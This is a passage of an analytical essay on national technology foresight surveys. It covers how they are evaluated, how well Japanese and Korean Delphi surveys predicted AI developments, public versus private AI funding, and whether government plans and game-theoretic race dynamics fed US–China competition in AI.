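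Ministers gave a more flattering account. In Hansard (1998), the science minister, John Battle, said that well over £350 million had gone into joint research "reflecting Foresight priorities" since 1995. The total included private money, and almost any project would have matched at least one of the programme's 360 recommendations. Battle accepted that it was too early to assess the programme's ultimate effects. Hansard's *Technology foresight programme* lists some of the easier measures his predecessors had chosen, such as how many people took part, how much networking they did and how many companies joined research projects. The Royal Society had asked for an independent appraisal and a cost-benefit analysis before any full repeat of the exercise.

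Britain's next successful round began in 2002 and consisted of separate projects. One, on cognitive systems, was close to AI because it brought together research on brains and on intelligent machines. *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) reports that this project offered funds for cross-disciplinary proposals but was not meant to influence policy beyond research. A project on flooding had a much clearer effect. The environment ministry used it heavily in its long-term strategy, and the Treasury said it had helped to keep flood funding high in the 2004 spending review. Unlike the cognitive systems project, the flood project had a ministry with an obvious use for its results. Across the whole round, evaluators found new work within existing programmes rather than entirely new programmes.

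Evaluators elsewhere have often studied the process of foresight more than its results. *Benchmarking the Colombian Foresight Programme against practices in Europe and South America* (Popper, Keenan and colleagues, 2008) used two databases and interviews to compare 32 Colombian projects with 643 other exercises. It compared ten features, including sponsors, participants, duration, methods and the number of outputs, but none measured whether anyone acted on the findings. Every Colombian project was aimed at the government and researchers, though they may never have read the reports. The projects covered subjects such as milk, malaria vaccines and fish farming, and none was specifically about AI.

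Georghiou and Keenan (2006), in *Evaluation of national foresight activities*, argue that how to evaluate a foresight exercise depends on why the government held it, since some governments want to set priorities and others want to build networks. Their broader scheme covers whether the organisers ran the exercise efficiently, what effects it had, and whether something else would have worked better. The last question matters most for AI, and evaluators rarely answer it. According to Meissner (2012), evaluators first checked whether forecasts were accurate, then whether priorities were followed and networks formed, and later whether broad networks existed at all. The later criteria suit programmes with broader aims, but they are also easier to meet.

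Meissner also surveyed managers of national foresight exercises, scored each country's foresight on eight criteria, and compared the scores with an innovation index. Countries with better scores tended to be more innovative, but rich countries with good universities can afford both foresight and innovation. As Cassingena Harper points out, the correlation doesn't show which caused which, and Meissner himself concluded that nobody could yet prove the long-term benefit of foresight scientifically.

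Cassingena Harper reviewed programmes in more than a dozen countries and found that foresight helped governments identify priorities and build agreement, but that no evaluation had conclusively shown an effect on a country's innovation or competitiveness. Luxembourg was one of the clearest cases of influence on funding. An exercise there narrowed the options to 19 research fields and six priorities, which the government then used to target its programmes. The exercise helped direct the money, but the government had decided separately to increase public research funding, which it already expected to grow sevenfold in eight years.

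### Why it is hard to give foresight the credit

Most evaluations of foresight programmes come too early to show long-term effects, such as any influence a survey had on a student's choice of subject or a minister's decision ten years later. Havas and colleagues could draw on only four evaluations, all finished no more than three years after the exercises ended. Britain's exercise was still running when it was evaluated.

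Foresight results can also influence policy long after people have forgotten their source. Evaluators of Hungary's 1997–2001 programme called its reports a "reservoir of knowledge", which reached policymakers through participants' contacts or because a suitable text was available when someone needed it. Such influence is easy to miss, but anyone can also defend an exercise with no visible effect by claiming that its results may still be used.

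Politicians can make foresight look more influential than it was by citing it for a decision they have already made. Havas and colleagues warn that when an exercise is close to ministers, officials may reinterpret the results to suit political purposes. Such a programme therefore has more chances to influence a budget, but also more chances to be used to justify decisions already made. South Korea has one of the closest legal links between foresight and policy, yet Cassingena Harper reports doubts there about whether continued spending on foresight produces tangible results.

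A better test would compare similar topics in the same survey that ranked just above and just below a funding threshold. If those just above it later received much more money, the ranking would probably be the reason. This is nearly impossible for AI, because governments rarely publish a threshold and AI is spread across many topics. BetterEvaluation's *Foresight evaluation* notes that government evaluations have mostly asked whether organisers ran an exercise properly, though interest in whether the exercise affected decisions is growing.

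### How much could public money change?

Even if a survey persuaded a government to spend more on AI, private investors have usually spent far more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares $20.4 billion of American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. The previous year's edition allows a fairer comparison because it gives private totals for the same 12 years as the public ones.

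| Country | Public, 2013–24 ($ billion) | Private, 2013–24 ($ billion) | Private dollars per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.4 | 470.9 | 23 |
| Britain | 1.6 | 28.2 | 18 |
| Germany | 0.5 | 13.3 | 26 |
| France | 0.3 | 11.1 | 35 |

The European public figures cover contracts but omit many research grants, so they understate public funding. Both columns also include spending on things other than research. Governments sign contracts to buy finished software, and investors pay for data centres, salaries and advertising. The ratios are therefore rough, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for public money to have been the main source of funding.

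The gap between public and private funding has changed quickly in recent years. The British government was catching up in 2024, when its public contracts reached $454 million, about a tenth of the $4.5 billion invested privately that year. In the United States, private investment more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Japan's greatly enlarged AI budget for fiscal 2026 is a little over $3 billion, about 1 per cent of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025.

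China is the main exception. Its private AI investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion, and The Next Web (2026), summarising the AI Index, reports that the American figure was 23 times as large. Stanford HAI cautions that private totals probably understate Chinese spending because they leave out the state's guidance funds. The index also found that American models outperformed Chinese ones by less than three percentage points, so far more private investment had produced a fairly small lead. Companies in other countries can learn from published research and freely available models without paying for the original work.

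The United States also leads in the number of models. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable American models released in 2025, 30 Chinese ones and 5 South Korean ones. Third place is impressive for a country of South Korea's size, and its government did help companies build models. But that programme began as a response to language models developed abroad, and the United States, which released ten times as many notable models, had no national foresight survey.

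Public money can still matter a great deal where companies have little reason to invest, most clearly in basic research, where a small grant can keep a field going before it is profitable. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, began supporting a group under Geoffrey Hinton that worked on neural networks. Few companies were interested at the time. Hinton and two of his students won the image-recognition contest in 2012. A good foresight survey could have influenced AI's pace most during this period, but Japan's surveys in those years almost ignored AI.

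Governments also pay for most of AI researchers' training. Since 2020 the NSF has given national AI research institutes, mostly at universities, about $20 million each over five years. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but it would have less reason to train students who might work for a competitor. Immigration rules may matter as much as grants, because researchers often study in one country and work in another.

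Computing has become too expensive for most universities. In January 2024 the NSF began a pilot that gives American researchers access to government supercomputers and to computing that companies donate. India's programme subsidises chips for start-ups as well as researchers. Such schemes affect who can work on AI, and perhaps which questions they study, more than they affect the size of the biggest models.

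A government can strongly influence a narrow market by buying its products, as Chinese police forces did with facial recognition. It has less influence over general-purpose models, which companies sell to hundreds of millions of people. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $800 million would be less than 0.3 per cent of that year's private investment in American AI.

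## How well did the surveys predict AI?

The surveys listed many of AI's current abilities years in advance, but their dates were much less useful. In Japan's 2019 survey, experts expected natural conversation and convincing machine-made text several years later than they arrived. In 2014, experts had expected robots to be doing most dangerous maintenance work by 2025, which did not happen. Experts also tended to put most technologies, not only AI, about ten years away whenever they were asked.

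### How to count a hit

Foresight bodies usually check an old survey by counting how many of its topics came true. Choi and Choi give the result for South Korea's first survey, from 1994, in which experts expected 1,109 technologies to exist by 2010. An evaluation found that 470 existed in full, 331 in part and 308 not at all.

The survey's hit rate is 42.4 per cent (470 of 1,109) if only full realisation counts, and 72.2 per cent (801 of 1,109) if partial realisation counts too. Choi and Choi give the higher figure as the survey's accuracy. Counting each partial case as half would make it 57.3 per cent, so the result depends mainly on how evaluators treat these cases. Choi and Choi explain that some technologies were judged partially realised because they had several components or because the original idea was ambiguous, so the verdict depended on the evaluator's point of view. Counting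 partial cases therefore favours vague topics, which are hard to mark as complete misses.

When NISTEP reviewed its 1971 survey about 20 years later, it found that roughly two thirds of the topics had come true at least in part, but fewer than a third in full.

Technical difficulty was the most common obstacle to the Korean technologies, at 33 per cent. Low economic feasibility accounted for another 15.8 per cent and lack of social need for 10.4 per cent, so experts had also misjudged what people would want or pay for.

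A hit rate also ignores anything the experts left out. Japan's 2010 survey had no topic that named AI, and this omission could not lower its hit rate. For AI, comparing the dates given in individual predictions with actual events is more informative.

### Seven dated predictions

The predictions in the table come from two NISTEP reports, *ICT・アナリティクス分野の調査結果*, which covers the information technology topics in the 2014 survey, and *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), which gives early results from the next survey. "Works" is the expected year of technical success, and "in use" is the expected year of practical use in Japan.

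| Survey | Technology | Works | In use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Speech translation that performs like a simultaneous interpreter in business | 2025 | 2030 | Several large companies offered live speech translation by 2025 |
| 2014 | Automatic checking of large software and repair of minor bugs | 2024 | 2025 | Repair arrived about on time, but full checking did not |
| 2014 | Robots for dangerous work on roads, railways and power lines, doing most of it once in use | 2023 | 2025 | People still did most of this work in 2025 |
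| 2019 | Text, images and sound that seem natural to people | 2027 | 2029 | Widely used by 2023 |
| 2019 | Conversation that feels natural | 2028 | 2030 | Widely used in text by 2023 |
| 2019 | Automatic writing, debugging and testing of programs | 2029 | 2032 | Many professional programmers used it by 2025 |
| 2019 | Self-driving vehicles and drones for local transport and deliveries | 2027 | 2031 | Limited services so far |

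The largest error concerned machine-written text. Less than 12 months after NISTEP closed the 2019 survey on 14 June, OpenAI reported that people could tell short news articles by its GPT-3 model from human ones only about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. ChatGPT brought such text to the public in late 2022, about six years before the experts expected it to be in ordinary use. The experts also rated the topic's importance at only 0.74 on a scale from −2 to +2, against 1.57 for the farm technology that ranked first. A ministry that relied on this survey would have had little reason to prepare for language models, and would have thought it had plenty of time.

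The experts were too optimistic about machines that do physical work. Besides the maintenance robots, respondents in 2014 expected that by 2025 there would be a working system that let elderly and disabled people live ordinary lives without human carers, and that it would be in use by 2028. They rated both topics as highly important and thought Japan was strong in them. So the surveys gave the most encouragement to the kind of AI that developed most slowly, and this may have reinforced Japan's existing preference for robots.

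Self-driving is harder to judge because the forecast dates have not yet passed. The 2019 topic was about maintaining public transport in the regions and changing how goods move, which needs far more than the services running so far. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and Japan allowed its first driverless public service in 2023, on a short route in Fukui. A 2014 topic was plainly too ambitious. It described vehicles and pedestrians coordinating so well that cities could in effect abolish traffic lights, with a working system expected in 2025.

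These seven predictions are not a random sample, and a different choice would produce a different score. Many also pose the problem of partial credit that the Korean evaluators faced. Respondents in 2014 expected AI to replace human referees in sports such as football, with working technology in 2022 and ordinary use in 2025. Football introduced semi-automated offside decisions at the 2022 World Cup, and Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025, but human referees still run football matches. An evaluator could reasonably count this prediction as a hit, a partial hit or a miss.

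The forecast for medical diagnosis was similar. For one topic from 2014, experts predicted that advanced automatic diagnosis, using simulations based on the design of biological systems, would arrive in 2025. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reported that the company's system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard simulated cases, against 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. The experts were roughly right about the date. But the Microsoft system asks questions and orders tests, much as a doctor would, so a ministry that had funded the method described in the topic would have backed a different line of research.

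### Usually about ten years away

The 2014 survey was more accurate on language and software than the 2019 survey, although its experts knew less about deep learning. It was probably more accurate because the 2014 experts gave nearly every topic a similar date.

In Japan's 2014 survey, respondents expected about 95 per cent of the information technology topics to work by 2025. In its 2019 survey, respondents expected 84 of the 107 topics in the equivalent field to become technically possible between 2026 and 2030. South Korea's fourth survey, which KISTEP carried out in 2010 and 2011, had an average expected date of 2021 across all fields. In all three surveys, respondents expected the typical technology to take about ten years. The dates from Japan's 2014 survey look accurate because capable language models happened to arrive about ten years later.

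One topic appeared in both Japanese surveys in almost the same words. It described society agreeing on how people and machines should live together, with new laws and a new version of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Respondents in 2014 expected the groundwork by 2025 and the agreement by 2030. In 2019, respondents expected both in 2035, ten years later than the earlier forecast for the groundwork and five years later than the one for the agreement.

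NISTEP noticed the clustering. Its panels had written topics with 2050 in mind and were surprised by how early the forecast dates were. NISTEP concluded that information technology moves so fast that experts can't judge with confidence more than 10 to 15 years ahead. Yokoo, Koshiba and Ogasawara (2015), all of NISTEP, wrote that a long-range outlook can have no basis other than experts' intuition. If so, averaging thousands of people's answers makes the estimate more stable but doesn't add much knowledge.

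The 2014 dates also look firmer and earlier than the full set of answers would justify, because NISTEP calculated them without the respondents who answered "will not happen" or "don't know". For quite a few topics, these groups were large.

### Expert-level AI

The panel that wrote the AI topics in 2014 chose not to ask whether AI would surpass human experts, because it considered this purely a milestone and preferred topics with a more direct effect on daily life and industry. The closest topic it included was a robot that would start with a small child's ability to perceive and learn, then learn an adult's working skills from people. Respondents expected the robot to work in 2030 and to be in use in 2037.

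The choice was understandable for a survey meant to inform spending, because a ministry can fund a maintenance robot more easily than a milestone. But it left policymakers with no estimate for the development that would matter most if it happened, and no measure of how much experts disagreed about it.

The question returned two surveys later, in 2024. The topics that Kishimoto and Tomizawa list include general-purpose AI that performs better than experts, which scored 79 out of 100 for importance, and hypothesis-testing AI, which scored only 72. Respondents gave higher scores to AI for office counters (80) and for planning government policy (85).

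AI has since advanced quickly in research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was proved with AI. Laboratory science is slower to automate because a person or machine has to handle the materials.

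AI performs less evenly across expert work in general. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. So in December 2026 AI surpasses experts at some very difficult tasks but still falls short on most of these ordinary commercial projects. This unevenness cannot be described well in a survey topic where respondents give a single year for AI reaching "expert level".

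A project in Japan's Moonshot programme, led by Yoshitaka Ushiku of the company Omron Sinic X, aimed for an AI robot that could generate new hypotheses by 2025 and get a research paper accepted by 2030. In 2025 a paper by an AI system from Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, passed peer review at a workshop of a machine learning conference. The paper was about machine learning and needed no robot or laboratory, so it met only the part of the 2030 target that involved reasoning and writing, but it did so about five years early.

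### A roadmap reviewed by one of its authors

In 2009 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the computer scientist Li Guojie published a roadmap for information technology to 2050, China's main long-range forecast for computing. Hong reviewed it against events in 2025 and found that many of its important judgements still held. He had been a member of the group, and he thanks Li for advice on the review.

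The roadmap's central forecast was that computing would not settle into slow, incremental improvement. The group reasoned from the theory of long economic waves that fundamental inventions had peaked in the 1940s and might peak again in the 2020s and 2030s. It expected sweeping change between 2020 and 2035, with the new mainstream technology becoming clear after 2020. Hong thinks AI's rapid progress has confirmed the forecast.

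The group deserves some credit for naming the science of intelligence as one of four parts of the coming revolution, three years before deep learning's breakthrough. But the other three were high-performance computing, network science and computational thinking, and a breakthrough in any of them would also have fitted the forecast. It was also fairly safe to predict a major change in computing at some point in a 15-year period.

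The roadmap's forecast that computing swings between central and distributed machines about every 20 years is even harder to disprove. Hong finds support for it both in AI programs that run on personal computers and in the linking of large computing centres, so evidence in either direction counts in its favour.

The more specific forecast was that software development would improve in the manner of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Hong points to Google, where AI was producing more than a quarter of new code. This forecast was more accurate, although the 20 to 30 per cent of their time that he says programmers saved was well short of a regular doubling.

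Hong's own short-term judgements were less accurate. He wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI's work on GPT-5 had run into difficulty and that the gains from training larger models on text might have reached a ceiling. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and much stronger models have followed. He did recognise that letting a model reason for longer before it answers could get past that ceiling. He expected the fundamental inventions behind AI with general human abilities to take another 10 to 20 years, which is close to the interval survey respondents tend to choose.

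### Where the errors came from

Foresight bodies organise their panels by existing field. NISTEP's slides from May 2019 show that its panels used the previous survey's topics as a reference. In 2014, the panel on how people interact with computers began with the old list, removed topics that had come true or seemed impossible, and added new ones. Reusing topics makes surveys easier to compare over time, but it also carries old categories forward.

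Dividing AI into separate topics was a serious problem for the surveys. The 2019 survey had topics for conversation, text generation, film translation, programming and secretarial work, each with its own date. Large language models made rapid progress on all of them at once because they learn from text in general. An expert could judge each topic sensibly and still miss the possibility that one method would work for all of them. Takeo Igarashi, who wrote up the 2014 results on human–computer interaction, had a related worry that a survey with themes fixed in advance might not capture a field whose aims were still unsettled.

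In 2014, respondents also rated topics on computer vision and language as low in uncertainty and unlikely to involve a sudden break with the past. NISTEP's report linked these ratings to the field's record of steady progress through carefully collecting and analysing data. The experts were right that more data would help, but underestimated how much.

The Delphi procedure itself added little to the error. Yokoo and Koshiba found that repeating the questions in the 2014 survey changed the median date for only about 20 per cent of topics. When the date did change, it usually moved later, which made the forecast worse for technologies that were about to arrive early.

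Experts are often too optimistic about their own specialism. *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and foresight* (Tichy, 2004) found this in an Austrian Delphi survey, where people with the most expertise in a topic tended to be the most optimistic about it. This could help explain why experts expected robots too early, but not why they expected language models too late.

The five-year gap between surveys mattered more. According to its invitation to respondents, NISTEP opened the next survey on 20 June 2024, five years and six days after the previous one closed. GPT-3 and ChatGPT appeared in between, while the latest full survey's forecast for natural machine conversation remained 2028. Koiwai reports that only one of the ten topics ranked most important in the 2024 survey had also been in the top ten of the smaller 2021 follow-up. Some of that change came from new topics and wording,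 but it suggests that a priority ranking can go out of date well before the next survey.

### Did anyone else do better?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers expected AI to surpass people at translating languages by 2024, writing school essays by 2026 and driving a lorry by 2027. Like the Japanese respondents, they were reasonably close on translation and too late on writing. They were specialists in the field, so a lack of expertise can't explain all of the Japanese errors.

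Even forecasters who already knew about ChatGPT have mostly underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

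These forecasts covered months and often concerned a single measurable result, so they were much easier than a survey question about the next 30 years. Many were still too low, which suggests that more frequent surveys would have reduced the error without removing it. The company leaders scored better and knew about unreleased models, but they also had products to sell and money to raise, so governments had reason not to simply believe them.

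## Did national foresight speed up competition in AI?

National foresight surveys probably did little to speed up competition in AI. China's 2017 AI Plan, a national strategy rather than a survey, did more. For years, American officials and executives pointed to China's ambitions when they asked for more spending on AI or for limits on China's access to chips. But competition between companies, especially after ChatGPT, explains more of the speed than any government document does.

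### How an exercise could feed a race

A foresight exercise can rank a country against its rivals. Japan's surveys ask experts how competitive the country is, and South Korea's technology level evaluation estimates how many years South Korea would need to catch up with the leader. A minister can use the gap to argue for a bigger budget. But a ranking can also reassure people. In 2018 Ding built an index of each country's share of the world's AI capabilities, based on chips, data, research and companies. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States scored 33. China was ahead only in access to data.

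A foresight exercise can also publish an ambition that rivals read as a threat. If a government announces that it will lead the world in AI by 2030, other governments have reason to worry about that deadline, whether or not the first has the means to meet it. Such statements are common in national strategies but rare in Delphi surveys, because the surveys mostly ask experts what is likely to happen.

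Finally, a foresight exercise can help lobbies argue for public money, as easily in a rival country as at home. A laboratory or company that asks for funding sounds less self-interested if it can cite a foreign government's plan. The people who use this argument don't have to believe it. In 1983 DARPA's director used Japan's Fifth Generation project to win money from Congress, although he didn't consider Japan a major threat.

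### What Americans made of the 2017 plan

China's State Council released its AI plan on 20 July 2017. That same week, an Axios reporter inferred in *China declares AI war with U.S.* that China would spend "much, much more" on AI research than the United States, while admitting that nobody had comprehensive figures. But the amounts in the plan were targets for industrial output, and Acharya and Arnold later estimated that the two countries' public spending on AI research was on about the same scale.

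A few months later Allen, in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, called for a "surge of focus and funding" like the one that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik. He relied partly on a warning from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, and used the Chinese plan to argue against a proposed 10 per cent cut in the National Science Foundation's AI budget. Allen also wrote that China aimed to lead the world by 2025, but the plan sets that goal for 2030, and its 2025 goal covers only some technologies.

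Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about talk of an AI race almost at once, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in November 2017. They thought such talk partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and states such as China had announced ambitious goals. But they considered the talk itself dangerous, as well as an actual race. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely.

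By April 2019, more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, according to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), and the White House and the Pentagon had both issued their own documents.

Ding has spent years correcting Western readings of the plan. In a 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he said many Western observers had assumed the plan meant China was a leader in AI. He estimated that Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Chinese models have since come much closer to American ones, so the alarm of 2017 now looks less exaggerated.

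Chinese readers made a similar mistake about the United States. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* quotes the analyst Elsa Kania, who says Chinese readers took the Obama administration's 2016 reports as a sign that a major American AI strategy was coming. That strategy largely failed to appear. Ding also says the Chinese military increased its investment in AI after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" technology strategy in 2014. So the two countries were already reacting to each other's documents before July 2017.

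### From the plan to the chip controls

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The commission wanted more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

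The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Some people who called for more spending stood to gain from it. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, the key work on the restrictions was done by several people who had overlapped at the research centre CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked on the commission. The commission had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment a year before the restrictions, so its work probably contributed to the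 decision. But officials also feared that whichever country first built artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain a lasting advantage, and they could have reached that view without any Chinese plan.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes the controls and China's response as a snowball effect, in which each side's measures provoke harsher ones from the other. In August 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) likewise expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency. But China had set up a national chip fund in 2014, so the controls strengthened an existing policy.

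American policy has not been consistent either. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", but it also let Nvidia resume sales of H20 chips to China, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that the United States hasn't always behaved like a country in a race.

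### Sovereign AI

Many other governments now want "sovereign" AI, meaning models and computing power under their own country's control. In 2018 the investor Ian Hogarth had already argued in *AI Nationalism* that rapid progress in machine learning could create instability between states. But most of the large programmes, such as Japan's and India's computing schemes, South Korea's national models and the EU's planned gigafactories, came after ChatGPT. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are also building their own AI industries, and the Middle East Institute reports that each wants to lead the region in AI.

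Governments have been fairly open about reacting to others, as Japan was with its computing scheme. Rivalry between the superpowers gives them another reason to develop their own AI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a superpower preparing for a war fought with AI would also guard its best systems from third countries. A government that expects this can't rely on buying what it needs. Most of these national programmes have little chance of producing the world's best model, so they are more like insurance against losing access to foreign AI than attempts to take the lead.

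The table separates the links that documents support from those that rest on inference.

| Link | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan to American calls for AI funding | Allen cited the plan | Documents |
| Those calls to the American AI Initiative of 2019 | Timing | Inference |
| China's plans to the commission's advice | The commission listed them as a concern | Documents |
| The commission to the 2022 chip controls | Earlier recommendation, and one person in common | Documents for the contact, inference for the cause |
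| Chip controls to Chinese self-sufficiency | Analysts saw a harder push, but the policy is older | Inference |
| Foreign language models to sovereign AI | Some governments gave this reason | Documents |
| 2017 plan to sovereign AI | Most large programmes followed ChatGPT | Inference |

This chain starts with the plan, not the CAE's Delphi survey, which seems to have attracted no comparable attention in Washington.

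### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that companies drove the race and cited government plans to justify what they already wanted. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric in 2017, came to think that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

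Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data.

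Funding levels also fit the sceptics' view. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised around $2 billion. China's government has not made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably need. Falling costs have brought in new competitors, because a company can match an older model for much less than that model cost to develop. Transformer's article isn't independent of Ó hÉigeartaigh, though, since its author wrote the underlying research with him.

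The sceptics are probably right about most of the spending. Private investment in American AI is far larger than anything governments have provided, and it grew fastest after ChatGPT. Their argument is weaker for government policy. Allen used the plan to ask for public money five years before ChatGPT, and the chip controls came out a month before it. Talk of a race can also affect policy even when the people using it don't believe it. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that it is already racing.

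### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to examine when competition makes developers careless. Several teams, which could be companies or states, try to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

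A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and *e* is 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B of 1.2.

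- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. But it already wins half the time, and in those cases it now has an extra 0.01 chance of disaster, which cancels the gain. Both teams choose full safety. A wins by 0.5 to 0.2, and there is no risk.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The equilibrium safety level is half a team's capability, or 0.75 for A and 0.6 for B. A wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25 per cent risk of disaster.
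- **Both teams know both capabilities.** B could drop all its precautions and score 1.2. To be sure of staying ahead, A can't set its safety level above its lead of 0.3. A wins, with a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

If B's capability were only 0.4, A would lead by 1.1 and could adopt full safety and still win. The risk would then be zero if the teams knew both capabilities, but still 25 per cent if each knew only its own. Knowing both capabilities therefore lowers the risk when rivals are far apart and raises it when they are close. The next table gives averages over all possible capabilities, calculated with the paper's formulas.

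| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | µ | Risk, no knowledge | Risk, own capability known | Risk, all capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information usually means more danger. They note an exception, shown in the third row, in which teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own strength if enmity is low and skill matters little compared with cutting corners. Less enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, which would be a reason to worry about sovereign AI if more of its builders were near the frontier.

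### When information lowers the risk

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score only raises a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 88 per cent when it is 20.

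In one model of a technology race between states, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the plotted case, where enmity is high, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness exceeds 6. Below that, cutting corners raises the chance of winning so little that even close rivals take more care. States that can see they are far behind also have little reason to gamble. Decisiveness tends to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher near the end.

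The missile race of the 1950s resembles the American reaction to China's plan. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. A claim that rivals can't check may therefore make them race to catch up with a country that isn't ahead.

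Proof can also start a race if the two sides are close. Soviet engineers launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States prioritised its own delayed satellite project and launched a satellite four months later. Both cases fit the model, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

### Could shared foresight calm a race?

Foresight speeds up competition most when it produces a public goal that rivals can quote. China's experts were more modest than its 2030 goal suggested. In the CAE's survey, they gave the country's big data research a low score, and the plan's drafters admitted to weaknesses. Americans who relied on these assessments would have judged the gap between the two countries more accurately than those who relied on the goal.

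Rivals could therefore gain something from sharing surveys or running them together. Germany and Japan did so in the 1990s, though they were not racing to build dangerous technology. Work by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that sharing is safest for technologies that are decades away, the usual subject of foresight. Sharing is riskier for today's leading AI models. American and Chinese models are now close in ability, and if a small lead could decide the outcome, an exact comparison might encourage both sides to cut corners.

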